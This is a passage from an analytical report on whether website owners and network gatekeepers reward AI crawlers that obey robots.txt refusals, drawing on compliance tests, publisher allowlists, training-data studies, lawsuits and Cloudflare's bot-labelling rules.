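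Three AI crawlers scored poorly under the complete refusal: Bytespider (0.03), Applebot (0.04) and PerplexityBot (0.20). Applebot had obeyed the files in Liu and colleagues' test, so a gatekeeper that relied on only one of the two tests could misjudge Apple. Impostor bots may also have lowered some scores.

The newer evidence is less controlled. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* cites a TollBit report finding that 30% of AI bots' page fetches in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt rules. Violations are therefore common, but the figure doesn't show how they are divided among the large developers. The good marks for ChatGPT-User are certainly out of date, since OpenAI has withdrawn its promise.

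### Refusal compared with obedience

The table combines the AnswerIndex census and the count of the top million sites with the two tests. Where it shows a range, the crawler's refusal rate lies within it.

| Crawler | Purpose | Refusal rate, top 10,000 sites, November 2026 | Refusal rate, top million sites, 2025 | Six-month test, 2024–25 | Score under complete refusal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
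| CCBot | Training | 17.8% | 9.5% | Obeyed | No score |
| GPTBot | Training | 16.8% | 10.6% | Obeyed | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 14.3–17.8% | 9.1% | Obeyed | 1.00 |
| Bytespider | Training | 14.3–17.8% | No figure | Ignored the file | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT-User | Fetching for a user | 6.7–9.8% | 6.5% | Mixed | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | Search | 6.7–9.8% | 6.0% | Did not visit | 0.20 |
| OAI-SearchBot | Search | 6.7% | No figure | Obeyed | No score |

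Bytespider did worst in both tests, yet its refusal rate is at most one percentage point higher than GPTBot's and may be lower. PerplexityBot also scored badly, and Cloudflare publicly accused its operator of disguising crawlers, but sites refuse it much less often than they refuse GPTBot or ClaudeBot. A developer looking only at these rates would conclude that it should present its crawler as a search crawler, and would see almost no reason to make a training crawler obedient.

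Sites that mention crawlers by name are especially likely to refuse Bytespider. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that refusals of Bytespider outnumbered invitations by 17 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 for CCBot, 5 to 1 for GPTBot and 2 to 1 for OAI-SearchBot. TechnologyChecker, using Cloudflare's data on 4,242 files from September 2026, gives much lower ratios, but Bytespider's (3.8 to 1) is still well above GPTBot's (1.6 to 1). Bytespider's record may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because CCBot obeys robots.txt and still gets very few invitations. OpenAI has a popular assistant in which sites might want to appear and Common Crawl doesn't, which would explain the gap between CCBot and GPTBot even if conduct played no part.

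Complying with robots.txt does not appear to protect crawlers from being blocked at the edge, though the evidence on edge blocking is thinner. Sites have a reason to block Bytespider this way, since a robots.txt rule achieves nothing if the crawler ignores it. But many sites also block Anthropic's bots. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites with an ordinary browser's header and then with the names of two Anthropic bots. They found 1,433 sites that accepted the browser header but blocked the bots. Only 35 of those sites also had explicit rules about the two bots in robots.txt, so most had blocked a crawler that would probably have complied with such a rule. The website host Weebly blocked both ClaudeBot and Bytespider, although ClaudeBot had complied with robots.txt and Bytespider had not.

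Sites might care about how much traffic a crawler generates as well as whether it obeys their rules. According to 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024), the repair site iFixit reported in July 2024 that Anthropic's crawler had hit it nearly a million times in a day. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, said crawler traffic had cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges. A site that blocked a crawler for such reasons would be responding to its conduct, even if the crawler followed every rule in robots.txt. Heavy traffic could explain some refusals of ClaudeBot that otherwise look undeserved.

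Many site owners also don't know which crawlers obey robots.txt. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and 59% had never heard of the file. After reading an explanation, 77% of that group doubted that AI companies would respect it. An owner who expects every company to ignore the file has no reason to find out which ones obey it. The researchers' test suggests the artists were too pessimistic about the large companies' training crawlers but roughly right about the small assistant apps.

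Search Engine Journal reports that the share of sites GPTBot reached fell from 84% to 12% in server logs from the hosting company Hostinger, while the bots behind AI assistants expanded their reach. Hostinger attributes the decline of training bots such as GPTBot partly to blocking. But fewer than a fifth of sites in the censuses refuse GPTBot, so blocking cannot easily explain a 72-point drop. OpenAI may also have changed how much it crawls.

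### Allowlists and licences

A publisher with an allowlist has to decide about each crawler individually, so an allowlist would be the natural place to reward a developer's good record. Few publishers have one. Deck cites a Known Agents analysis of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites, about 2% of which refused all bots by default. Publishers with allowlists include some of the best known in news, and they have explained how they choose which crawlers to allow.

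Dow Jones's chief development officer, Nolly Evans, says the company wants bot operators to "negotiate and partner directly with us". Reuters switched to an allowlist in May 2026, and its executives told Digiday that a bot must offer a "fair value exchange" by licensing content, sending traffic, helping the site function, or helping it earn money. *Time* also switched that month and admits about 70 bots, including some that keep its website running.

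Digiday's *Inside The Atlantic's AI bot blocking strategy* describes the scorecard *The Atlantic* uses to decide which AI crawlers to block. The magazine admits OpenAI under a licensing deal, but other AI crawlers have to bring in readers or subscribers. Its chief executive, Nick Thompson, and its chief product officer meet weekly to review how many of each come from each AI platform. They have no fixed threshold, but Thompson gave an example. A subscriber pays $80 a year, so a company that brought in 1,000 subscribers would be worth $80,000, while one that brought in a single subscriber would be blocked.

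These criteria do not include whether a crawler obeys refusals. A crawler that has respected every refusal for years stays blocked if it has no licence and sends no readers. If its developer then signs a deal, the crawler is allowed in, even though its behaviour is the same. This has already happened with GPTBot. Liu and colleagues found 484 popular sites that removed their explicit restrictions on it between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. A few other publishers removed theirs without a public deal.

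Selling access can even favour developers that are willing to scrape. In the starting case of the payoff model, the whole web is worth 100, including 17 for refused content. A developer that obeys refusals ends up with 83, and one that ignores them ends up with 89.2. If publishers then offer a licence for all the refused content, a developer that would never ignore a refusal gains from any price below 17. One that is prepared to scrape gains only if the price is below 10.8, because it already has 89.2 without a licence. If publishers can tell the two apart and charge each the most it would pay, the obedient developer pays more for the same text.

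Better blocking removes this advantage. If edge blocking stops 90% of attempts, scraping leaves a developer with 80.7, which is less than it would get by obeying, so it too would pay up to 17. Lindsay Van Kirk of the magazine publisher People Inc. made a similar argument, saying that two-second delays and the cost of routing requests through home internet connections cut into scrapers' profits and push companies towards negotiation. People Inc. went from blocking about 2,100 bots to more than 30,000 when it adopted an allowlist. TollBit's chief executive, however, advises against blanket blocking because it encourages bots to hide.

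Publishers have a reasonable case for ignoring whether a crawler obeys them when they decide which ones to block. A crawler that stays away when asked has only respected the publisher's wishes, and letting it in for free would give away what the refusal was meant to protect. Harry Clarkson-Bennett of *The Telegraph* told the marketing firm BuzzStream that publishers block AI bots because there is "almost no value exchange", Press Gazette reports. Robert Thomson of News Corp, who regards a licence as the mark of a principled company, says News Corp will sue companies that don't pay.

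An allowlist may still indirectly help developers who obey it. Phil Andraos of Reuters said that a public list of approved bots gives the company a benchmark for spotting unauthorised scraping. If that leads to penalties for unauthorised scrapers, developers will have more reason to obey the list, even though Reuters offers them nothing for doing so.

Websites were selecting crawlers by the traffic they bring before AI crawlers existed. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues recount that an early study of more than 7,500 robots.txt files found sites favouring popular search engines roughly in line with their market share. A later study of 2.2 million files found that the top two search engines generally had equal access. Selecting by traffic favours established companies, because a newcomer cannot show that it brings readers until sites let it in.

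The same preference helps bots whose operators don't promise to obey robots.txt. Press Gazette reports that among the 50 biggest news sites BuzzStream analysed, 32 permitted Perplexity-User, more than permitted any other bot in the analysis, and 24 permitted ChatGPT-User. Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt, so some publishers may have seen no point in refusing it. Others may have wanted to appear in Perplexity's answers.

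### Outdated and copied rules

Refusals that look selective can be accidents. In July 2024, 404 Media reported that hundreds of sites were refusing two Anthropic bots, "anthropic-ai" and "Claude-Web", that the company no longer used. Many of these sites, including those of Reuters and Condé Nast, did not refuse ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic was running. Site owners had copied old lists from one another. The *Wall Street Journal* and other News Corp sites were refusing a "Perplexity-ai" bot that may never have existed.

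Anthropic responded that it had set ClaudeBot to honour refusals that used the two old names. This was careful in the sense used here, because the company could have kept collecting pages from sites that did not name its current crawler. But a site owner with an outdated list would not have noticed the difference, and so could not have rewarded the company for it.

Websites continued to block Anthropic's old crawler names. Ahrefs' *The AI Bots That ~140 Million Websites Block the Most* shows that explicit blocks grew during 2024 by 25% for anthropic-ai and 21% for Claude-Web. In the 2025 count of the top million sites, 6.1% refused Claude-Web, more than a year after Anthropic said it was no longer in use. Differences of a point or two between crawlers may therefore reflect which blocklist a site copied, and when, more than the site's opinion of the companies.

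Some website hosts also refuse AI crawlers in groups. Squarespace, a website builder, has a single setting that adds refusals of ten AI bots to a site's robots.txt file, and Liu and colleagues found it turned on at 17% of the Squarespace artist sites they studied. Carbonmade, a smaller host, refused GPTBot and CCBot on behalf of all its users. An artist who uses either service has no easy way to admit the crawlers that follow robots.txt and refuse the rest.

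Websites that copy these shared lists can end up refusing one company's crawlers because of another company's behaviour. Cory Dransfeldt, who maintains a public blocklist of AI bots, told 404 Media that he preferred to block aggressively "given the behavior of companies like Perplexity". Known Agents now tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, so keeping a more accurate list would take constant work.

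Even if a site wanted to respond to good conduct, crawlers might not read its new rules promptly. In Kim and colleagues' data, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week. A site that briefly relaxed its rules to see how a crawler behaved could end the trial before the crawler had read the new file.

### What refusing costs the site

A site that refuses crawlers may lose readers. News publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research published in April 2026 by Rutgers Business School and The Wharton School and reported by PPC Land. The decline also appeared in data on human browsing, so the loss of bot visits does not account for it.

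The estimate is surprisingly large. Thompson said that most AI platforms send *The Atlantic* almost no readers, and losing so few could not reduce a publisher's traffic by 7%. Perhaps assistants bring readers in ways that publishers can't trace, as when someone reads an answer that mentions a newspaper and later visits its site directly. Traffic to the publishers that blocked crawlers might also have fallen anyway, which is hard to rule out when publishers choose for themselves whether to block.

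Reuters reported no loss of traffic in the first weeks after it adopted its allowlist. It had monitored bots for two years and worked out which ones it could refuse without losing revenue, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to publishers that refuse AI crawlers indiscriminately. The savings from reduced bot traffic almost covered the price of its bot-blocking service, according to Alphonse Hardel, who runs its licensing business.

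Some publishers have reconsidered blocking AI crawlers because they fear losing readers. One executive said at a Digiday event that the company's search team had asked it not to block AI bots after visits from AI tools began to rise. A publisher with that worry would start by readmitting the crawlers that bring visitors, and a crawler that only collects training data brings none, however well it behaves.

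## What ignoring a refusal gains and risks

When a site refuses a developer's crawler, the developer can do without the pages or try to get them anyway. Leaving them out of the training data seems to do little harm to a general-purpose model, although the direct comparisons cover only small models. The pages are probably worth more to an assistant that looks things up for its users. The risks of taking them are harder to estimate, because the main lawsuits over crawling are unfinished and nobody has estimated how much Perplexity lost when Cloudflare stopped vouching for its bots.

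### What refused pages add to a model

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between two models that are alike except that only one learned from pages whose owners had opted out. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, and removed every site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, refused any of 11 named AI crawlers or refused crawlers in general. This removed 8% of the tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text.

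They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8%, and the one trained with them averaged 42.5%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, to simulate a future in which they all opt out, gave an average of 42.6%.

To study individual subjects, the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without refused pages from one field. The first two rows of the table come from the models trained from scratch, and the other rows come from this further training.

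| Subject and test | Score without refused pages | Score with refused pages |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (average of ten tests) | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| Facts from *New York Times* articles | 27.5 | 28.9 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Public health and science claims (Pinocchio) | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| News (Reuters-QA) | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Science facts (SciQ) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Fan and colleagues saw a consistent gain only in medicine, and even that is a little uncertain, since the medical pages did not raise the PubMedQA score in a shorter version of the test. The gain may also partly reflect how much text the researchers put back, because the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, against roughly 1 billion from news and 1.4 billion from maths and science. Among the models trained from scratch, the one without refused pages was also worse at recalling facts from tables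 and lists and at resisting claims altered to mislead it.

The losses are small partly because other sites republish what publishers refuse to share. About 0.35% of the documents in the full collection contained a long passage matching a *New York Times* article, and 0.27% still did after the researchers removed every site that refused. A developer can therefore obey the newspaper's refusal and still train on a good deal of its text, which reduces both what the developer loses by obeying and what the newspaper gains.

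These results don't show that a frontier developer would lose nothing by leaving out refused pages. The model trained without them has the higher general average only because of one test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5% and the other model scored 52.2%. Guessing earns 50% on that test. Without it, the averages are 41.1% for the model without refused pages and 41.4% for the other. On another test, with five possible answers, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing, and models that perform this poorly have little to lose. Larger models memorise more of their training data. Fan and colleagues add that their models were too small for a proper test of reasoning in maths and science.

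The comparison also doesn't test the effect of having less text, because both models were trained on 100 billion tokens and only the mix differed. A large developer that has already used most of the good text it can find would lose quantity as well by honoring refusals. The refusals date from January 2025, so sites that have opted out since then aren't counted.

Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, comes closer to a realistic scale, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025). In January 2025, the team fetched the robots.txt files it could reach from the million English and million non-English sites that contribute the most text to two large web collections. If a site refused AI crawlers, the team deleted its pages from every crawl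 back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

The team reports that Apertus is among the strongest fully open models on multilingual tests, so a developer can evidently build a capable model without the refused pages. But comparing Apertus with other developers' models can't show how much those pages would have improved it, because the models differ in many other ways. The team also applied refusals to old data. Many of the deleted pages were crawled before their owners objected, and most developers would have kept them. Publishers can't see these deletions in their server logs, so they are unlikely to reward them.

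How much content counts as refused depends heavily on how a developer treats sites that have expressed no preference. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which extends the project to images, reports that the team deleted only the sites that refuse. This removed about 2% of MINT-1T, a large collection of images and text, whereas keeping only sites in the team's database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

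### Live answers

All of this concerns training, but when an assistant fetches a page because a user has just asked about it, the user may need that specific page that day, and no copy may exist elsewhere. Demand is shifting toward this kind of fetching. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites TollBit data showing that visits by training crawlers fell about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by bots that fetch pages for live answers rose about 33%.

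This may help explain why OpenAI withdrew its promise to obey robots.txt for ChatGPT-User but not for GPTBot. If refused pages add little to training but a lot to live answers, a company loses little by having its training crawler obey robots.txt. OpenAI's own explanation is compatible with this.

### How often bots reach forbidden pages

Known Agents and TollBit both publish counts of how often bots break robots.txt rules, and both have a commercial interest in publishers worrying about bots because they sell controls for them. Known Agents sells traffic analytics, automatically updated robots.txt files and a service that identifies bots. TollBit sells bot paywalls, content controls and licensed access, and the first-half 2026 edition of its *State of the Bots* is titled "The Bad Bots".

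Their numbers still differ widely. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, states that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time. That figure covers all bots, including search engines and marketing tools, and AI-related bots make up only 28% of the bot traffic. If both percentages count visits and AI-related bots commit every violation, they would be breaking the rules on about 5% of their visits.

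TollBit's figures are higher. Its *State of the AI Bots* found that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the share had reached 30% by the last quarter of 2025, although WIRED gave 13% for the same quarter. ChatGPT-User had the highest share, with 42% of its fetches going to sites that had explicitly refused it.

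PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports the newest TollBit data, which covers the first half of 2026. On European sites, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit could identify reached forbidden pages. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites whose files named them. Because the region and apparently the unit of counting have changed since 2025, the lower figure doesn't show that violations have halved.

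TollBit counts any request for a page that robots.txt forbids as a violation, even if the operator says openly that its fetcher doesn't follow robots.txt. This fairly measures what publishers experience, but it doesn't distinguish operators who announce that policy from those who promise to comply and don't. A low count can also mislead, since few sites write rules for a bot they haven't heard of.

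Bots that use false identities distort these counts in both directions. Some of the disobedience that Kim and colleagues recorded came from impostors, so a developer can be blamed for visits it never made. Scrapers that pass for a person with a browser don't appear in the counts, and TollBit warns that agents working inside a consumer's browser look the same to a publisher as ordinary browsing. The true rate of evasion could therefore be well above the published figures, while the rate for any named developer could be below them.

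A test by DataDome, another seller of bot protection, is a better guide to how often sites stop a bot that ignores their refusal, which neither company's compliance figure measures. DataDome tried 10 automated visitors on 21,491 popular websites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let all 10 in and only 2.4% had full protection. If full protection means stopping all 10, the remaining 32.3% stopped between one and nine, and the average visitor had between a 6% and a 31% chance of being blocked.

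Sites that refuse AI crawlers probably defend themselves better than popular sites in general, many of which don't object to bots. But a well-funded scraper may be harder to stop than a test visitor. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that most sites can afford only one security provider, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools.

### Buying pages from an outside scraper

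A developer can get a site's pages without visiting it by paying another company to collect them. The site's records then show the supplier's visits but nothing about the developer. TollBit calls these services outsourced crawlers and notes that many do not follow robots.txt by default (TollBit, 2026).

A developer that buys text from suppliers can train on pages that someone else took while its own crawlers obey every refusal and score perfectly on a compliance test. The purchase can be innocent, because some suppliers have permission and a buyer may not know which pages came from sites that refused. But a careful developer has to ask its suppliers how they collect data, and a gatekeeper that watches only named crawlers will not notice whether it has asked.

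A developer that buys from a supplier pays part of the expected penalty through the price, because the supplier charges for the risk of blocks and lawsuits. The developer's own risk is smaller, unless a court is willing to hold it responsible for what it bought.

### What Perplexity's delisting cost it

Cloudflare's response to Perplexity in August 2025 is the clearest example of a gatekeeper penalising conduct. ChatGPT and Perplexity faced the same refusal in the same test, and only Perplexity lost its verified status. Cloudflare allowed verified bots by default at the time, as PPC Land explains, so losing that status affected Perplexity's access to many sites. Cloudflare also aimed its new blocking rules at Perplexity's disguised traffic, so hiding its declared name no longer guaranteed access.

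Perplexity was also unusually easy to catch. It runs an answer engine, so Cloudflare's engineers could test it by asking questions. A company that only trains on the content it collects can't be tested this way, because its model may appear months later and any familiar passage it produces could have come from a republished copy. The delisting punished careless conduct, but of a kind that leaves public evidence.

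Other gatekeepers do not seem to have followed Cloudflare's lead. In TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, 26% of North American sites used robots.txt to refuse Perplexity-User, which ignores the file, and the same share refused Anthropic's Claude-User, which obeys it. In Europe, 13% refused Perplexity-User and 9% refused Claude-User. Some sites may have blocked Perplexity at the network edge instead, which these figures would not show. Still, from this data, a developer would see almost no difference in how sites treat the two fetchers.

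### Reddit's lawsuits

Within months, two large websites had also sued Perplexity. One was Reddit, which has sued Anthropic as well. Reddit brought five claims against Anthropic under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic tried to move the case to federal court as a copyright matter, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

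The order decided only which court should hear the case, although parts of it read like findings against Anthropic. Fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence to copyright claims but not to a claim that someone broke a site's terms. If Reddit wins, ignoring a refusal could therefore become expensive even where copying the text is lawful.

Reddit's claims are about conduct, since it accuses Anthropic of returning after saying it would stay away. But Anthropic's openness also helps Reddit's case. Thompson listed "affirmative misrepresentations" among the grounds for the claims, and a company that had promised nothing about its crawlers could not be accused of breaking a promise. If courts award damages for broken promises but little for silently ignoring refusals, developers will have a reason to promise less.

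Reddit's other suit, filed in October 2025, accuses Perplexity and its supplier SerpApi, which sells data from search results, of taking Reddit posts from Google's results pages. A Manhattan federal judge let most of the case proceed on July 31, 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The case was still in progress that November, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

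Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, objects that Reddit doesn't own its users' posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. He also reports that a judge dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi in July 2026 but left Google free to file again. The law on buying scraped pages is therefore unsettled. Reddit has at least sued the alleged scraper and its customer together, which is better aimed than suing whichever company openly identifies its crawler. But an answer engine that shows its sources is far easier to trace than a company that buys text for training.

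### Amazon's lawsuit over shopping agents

Amazon sued Perplexity over a different kind of access, that of an AI agent that shops on Amazon for Perplexity's users. A district court temporarily barred the agent from the site in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.

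The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

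The penalty has gone away for now, for a reason that has little to do with care. If the user is the one who accesses the site, hacking law seems to treat an agent that announces itself much like one that does not. The ruling concerns a temporary ban and one kind of claim, so Amazon could still succeed on other grounds, such as contract. But the ruling strengthens the argument that Perplexity and OpenAI make for letting their fetchers ignore robots.txt.

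### Anthropic's settlement over pirated books

The largest known payment came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the company for downloading books from pirate libraries, not for crawling websites. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

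Anthropic paid because of its conduct rather than because it was easy to identify. Alsup distinguished the books it had bought and scanned from the ones it had taken, so he treated its careful conduct differently from its careless conduct. The payment also grew with the number of books, which preserved the marginal deterrence Stigler wanted.

Other companies that did the same thing may still avoid such penalties. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, and in June 2025 another judge in the same federal district ruled that its training on them was fair use. The settlement is also a poor guide to what a company might have to pay for ignoring robots.txt, because it covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and most web pages are not.

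### Values for the formula

In the payoff model, if no site rewards obedience and care costs nothing extra, a developer does better by evading refusals whenever the value of the refused content it can get, (1 − d)pV, is greater than the expected penalty F. The starting case set the refused share p at 0.17 and the chance of a block d at 0.4. Apertus's loss of English text suggests a p of about 0.08, and DataDome's test suggests a d between 0.06 and 0.31. If V, the value of the whole web, is again 100, the evader would gain between 5.5 and 7.5, and F would have to exceed that gain for obedience to be the better choice.

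That calculation gives every token equal value, which Fan and colleagues' results make doubtful. If refused pages supply only 1% of the web's training value, the gain falls below 1 and a small risk of a lawsuit is enough to deter evasion. For a medical model or an assistant that answers questions about today's news, the gain could be much larger than the refused pages' share of text implies. No experiment has yet measured the gain for a frontier model or for live answers.

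The value of d is also uncertain, because DataDome did not limit its test to sites that refuse AI crawlers. A developer needs the success rate of its own crawler, or its supplier's, on the sites that have refused it. TollBit's 30% cannot replace that rate, because it is the share of AI bots' fetches that broke a rule and does not depend on how many other attempts sites blocked.

F is the least certain of all. It depends on how likely someone is to detect the evasion and trace it to the developer, and on how much the developer loses if they do. Cloudflare showed that evasion by an answer engine can be detected, but there is no comparable evidence for training. Reddit's suits have produced no damages so far, and Amazon's ban on Perplexity lasted about five months.

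OpenAI's deal with News Corp is worth over $250 million, roughly a sixth of what Anthropic agreed to pay for the pirated books. For a developer that could either buy such a licence or scrape the same text, the licence would be cheaper only if the developer expected more than a one-in-six chance of a payment as large as Anthropic's. A single publisher would probably win much less than the owners of 500,000 books did, so the chance would have to be even higher.

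## Network companies that make access conditional

Few websites would gain enough from identifying well-behaved crawlers to justify the cost of checking. In the example with 100 developers, a site gained 10 by admitting those with clean records, but checking the records could cost it 12. A network company can check once and use the result for every customer. If it serves 1,000 such sites, the check still costs about 12, and the sites gain 10,000 in total.

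A network company also has better evidence than a single website does. A scraper that takes three pages from each of 50,000 websites looks like an ordinary visitor to each of them, but a company that filters traffic for all 50,000 sees 150,000 similar requests. But if the company misjudges a crawler, the mistake affects all its customers' sites at once.

Cloudflare announced new rules for AI crawlers on July 1, August 21 and September 15, 2026. These announcements are the best available test of whether a large gatekeeper can reward developers for how they behave. The July plan would have blocked Google's search crawler from many sites, while the September rules allow it under certain conditions.

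### The Verified label

To hold Cloudflare's Verified label, a bot must identify itself honestly and not abuse its access, and abuse can include what it does with a page afterwards. Lee and Becker describe three levels of use: "immediate", where the bot stores nothing; "reference", where it indexes the page, quotes excerpts and links back; and "full", where it summarises and reproduces the page. A bot that reproduces pages in full cannot be Verified, and Cloudflare removes the label from any bot it catches violating the level a site has stated.

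Until July 2026, Cloudflare let Verified bots in by default. It still blocks unverified bots by default, but a Verified bot now gets in only if the site allows its category, such as search. A site that refuses training therefore blocks even a training crawler with a perfect record.

### Web Bot Auth

Cloudflare can keep a fair record of a crawler's behaviour only if it knows which requests the crawler sent. Anyone can copy the name in a User-Agent header. Published IP addresses are better evidence, but operators have to keep the lists current, and a crawler that runs on rented servers may share its addresses with strangers. Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard that ChatGPT's agent uses, replaces these with a cryptographic signature. It works as follows:

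1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the crawler uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting, together with the time and an expiry time.
3. The crawler sends the signature in the request's headers and indicates where to find the public key.
4. The site, or the network company in front of it, uses the public key to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the sender must have had the private key.

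A site that receives a signature cannot reuse it to impersonate the crawler elsewhere, because the signature covers the first site's name. The expiry time limits how long anyone can replay it.

Signatures would prevent the kind of impersonation that Kim and colleagues found, in which bots used the names of better-behaved ones. They would also let gatekeepers build the long records that Stigler wanted penalties to depend on. But a signature proves only who sent a request. A scraper can register a domain, publish a key and sign everything it sends, and Web Bot Auth doesn't show what the scraper does with the pages.

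A scraper can leave its requests unsigned and pass for a person using a browser. Signing requests makes a crawler easier to refuse, so it is worthwhile for the operator only if gatekeepers treat signed requests better than unsigned ones that look human.

### July: sorting crawlers by purpose

On July 1, Cloudflare introduced separate controls for three categories of AI traffic: Search crawlers, Training crawlers, and Agents, which are bots such as ChatGPT-User that act for a person, usually in real time. A bot that does several of these things belongs to several categories.

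Cloudflare also announced that, starting September 15, the default settings for sites new to its network would block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements and allow Search bots on all pages. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the site's owner meant for people to see the page.

These categories don't depend on whether a bot obeys robots.txt. Claude-User obeys it, while OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will. Both fit the Agent category, so a site that blocks agents blocks both. A site's operator can still write a custom rule that admits one and refuses the other, if they know that the two bots differ in this way.

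Cloudflare's plan for mixed-use crawlers did depend on something operators could change, namely whether they used one crawler for both search and training. Cloudflare intended to apply the strictest relevant rule to each bot, so a site that blocked Training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, and drop out of those companies' search results. Site owners had until September 15 to opt out. If a company used separate crawlers, the site would block only the training one. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* concluded that the framework rewarded companies like OpenAI, which separate their crawlers, and punished Google, Apple and Microsoft, which don't.

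### August: four conditions for mixed-use crawlers

Seven weeks later, Cloudflare offered the search companies another way to keep their access. According to Lee, in *Say it once*, a mixed-use crawler could still visit a site that disallowed training if it met four conditions:

1. The crawler respects a no-training preference in robots.txt, by whatever mechanism.
2. Its operator gives sites a way to opt out of AI summaries.
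3. The operator shows each site which of its URLs were available for training, and provides metrics on its search results.
4. The operator can show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's traditional search results.

Crawlers that did not meet the conditions would stay blocked on those sites. Lee described this as making transparency "the price of admission". Unlike the three categories, the conditions clearly depend on an operator's conduct, since meeting each one requires the operator to give up or disclose something.

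Google had already met some of Cloudflare's requests. On June 3 it began testing a switch that lets a site opt out of its AI answers, and OSnews quotes its assurance that using the switch would not affect the site's ranking in other search results. But this is only Google's assurance about AI answers, whereas Cloudflare had asked for public evidence about sites that refuse AI training.

The reporting condition was much harder to meet. PPC Land found in August that no major operator offered URL-level reports of which pages it had taken for training. Google's new reports showed which pages appeared in AI responses and in what countries, but a page can appear in an answer without having been used for training. Publishers also wanted click data, which was not yet available when Google began offering the opt-out, according to *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026).

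Cloudflare introduced the conditions along with Bot Preference Sync, a feature that writes a site's robots.txt file from its owner's settings. If an owner disallows training, Cloudflare adds a group naming the relevant crawlers above the file's existing content and periodically updates the names. This should help with the outdated lists that left many sites disallowing crawlers Anthropic had retired. The feature also keeps the file consistent with the edge rules, which matters because, according to Lee, some crawlers treat a mismatch as a reason to ignore the file or try to get around the block.

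However, Bot Preference Sync works by category and does not read a site's custom rules. An owner who wants the file to make an exception for one well-behaved training crawler has to turn the feature off and write the file by hand. Owners who leave the feature on will keep treating all training crawlers alike.

Lee also announced milder defaults than those in the July plan. New customers who say their site earns money from advertisements start with training disallowed, and other new customers start with no restrictions. Many owners never change a default, so the defaults probably affect more sites than the finer controls do.

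### September: the Accountable label

On September 15, the day the July plan was due to take effect, Cloudflare introduced a label called Accountable for mixed-use crawlers and gave it to those of Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes the result as "a shared model" with the three companies. As Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, explains, the Training control now has four settings:

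| Training setting | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Admitted for search, with a request not to train | Blocked |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked |

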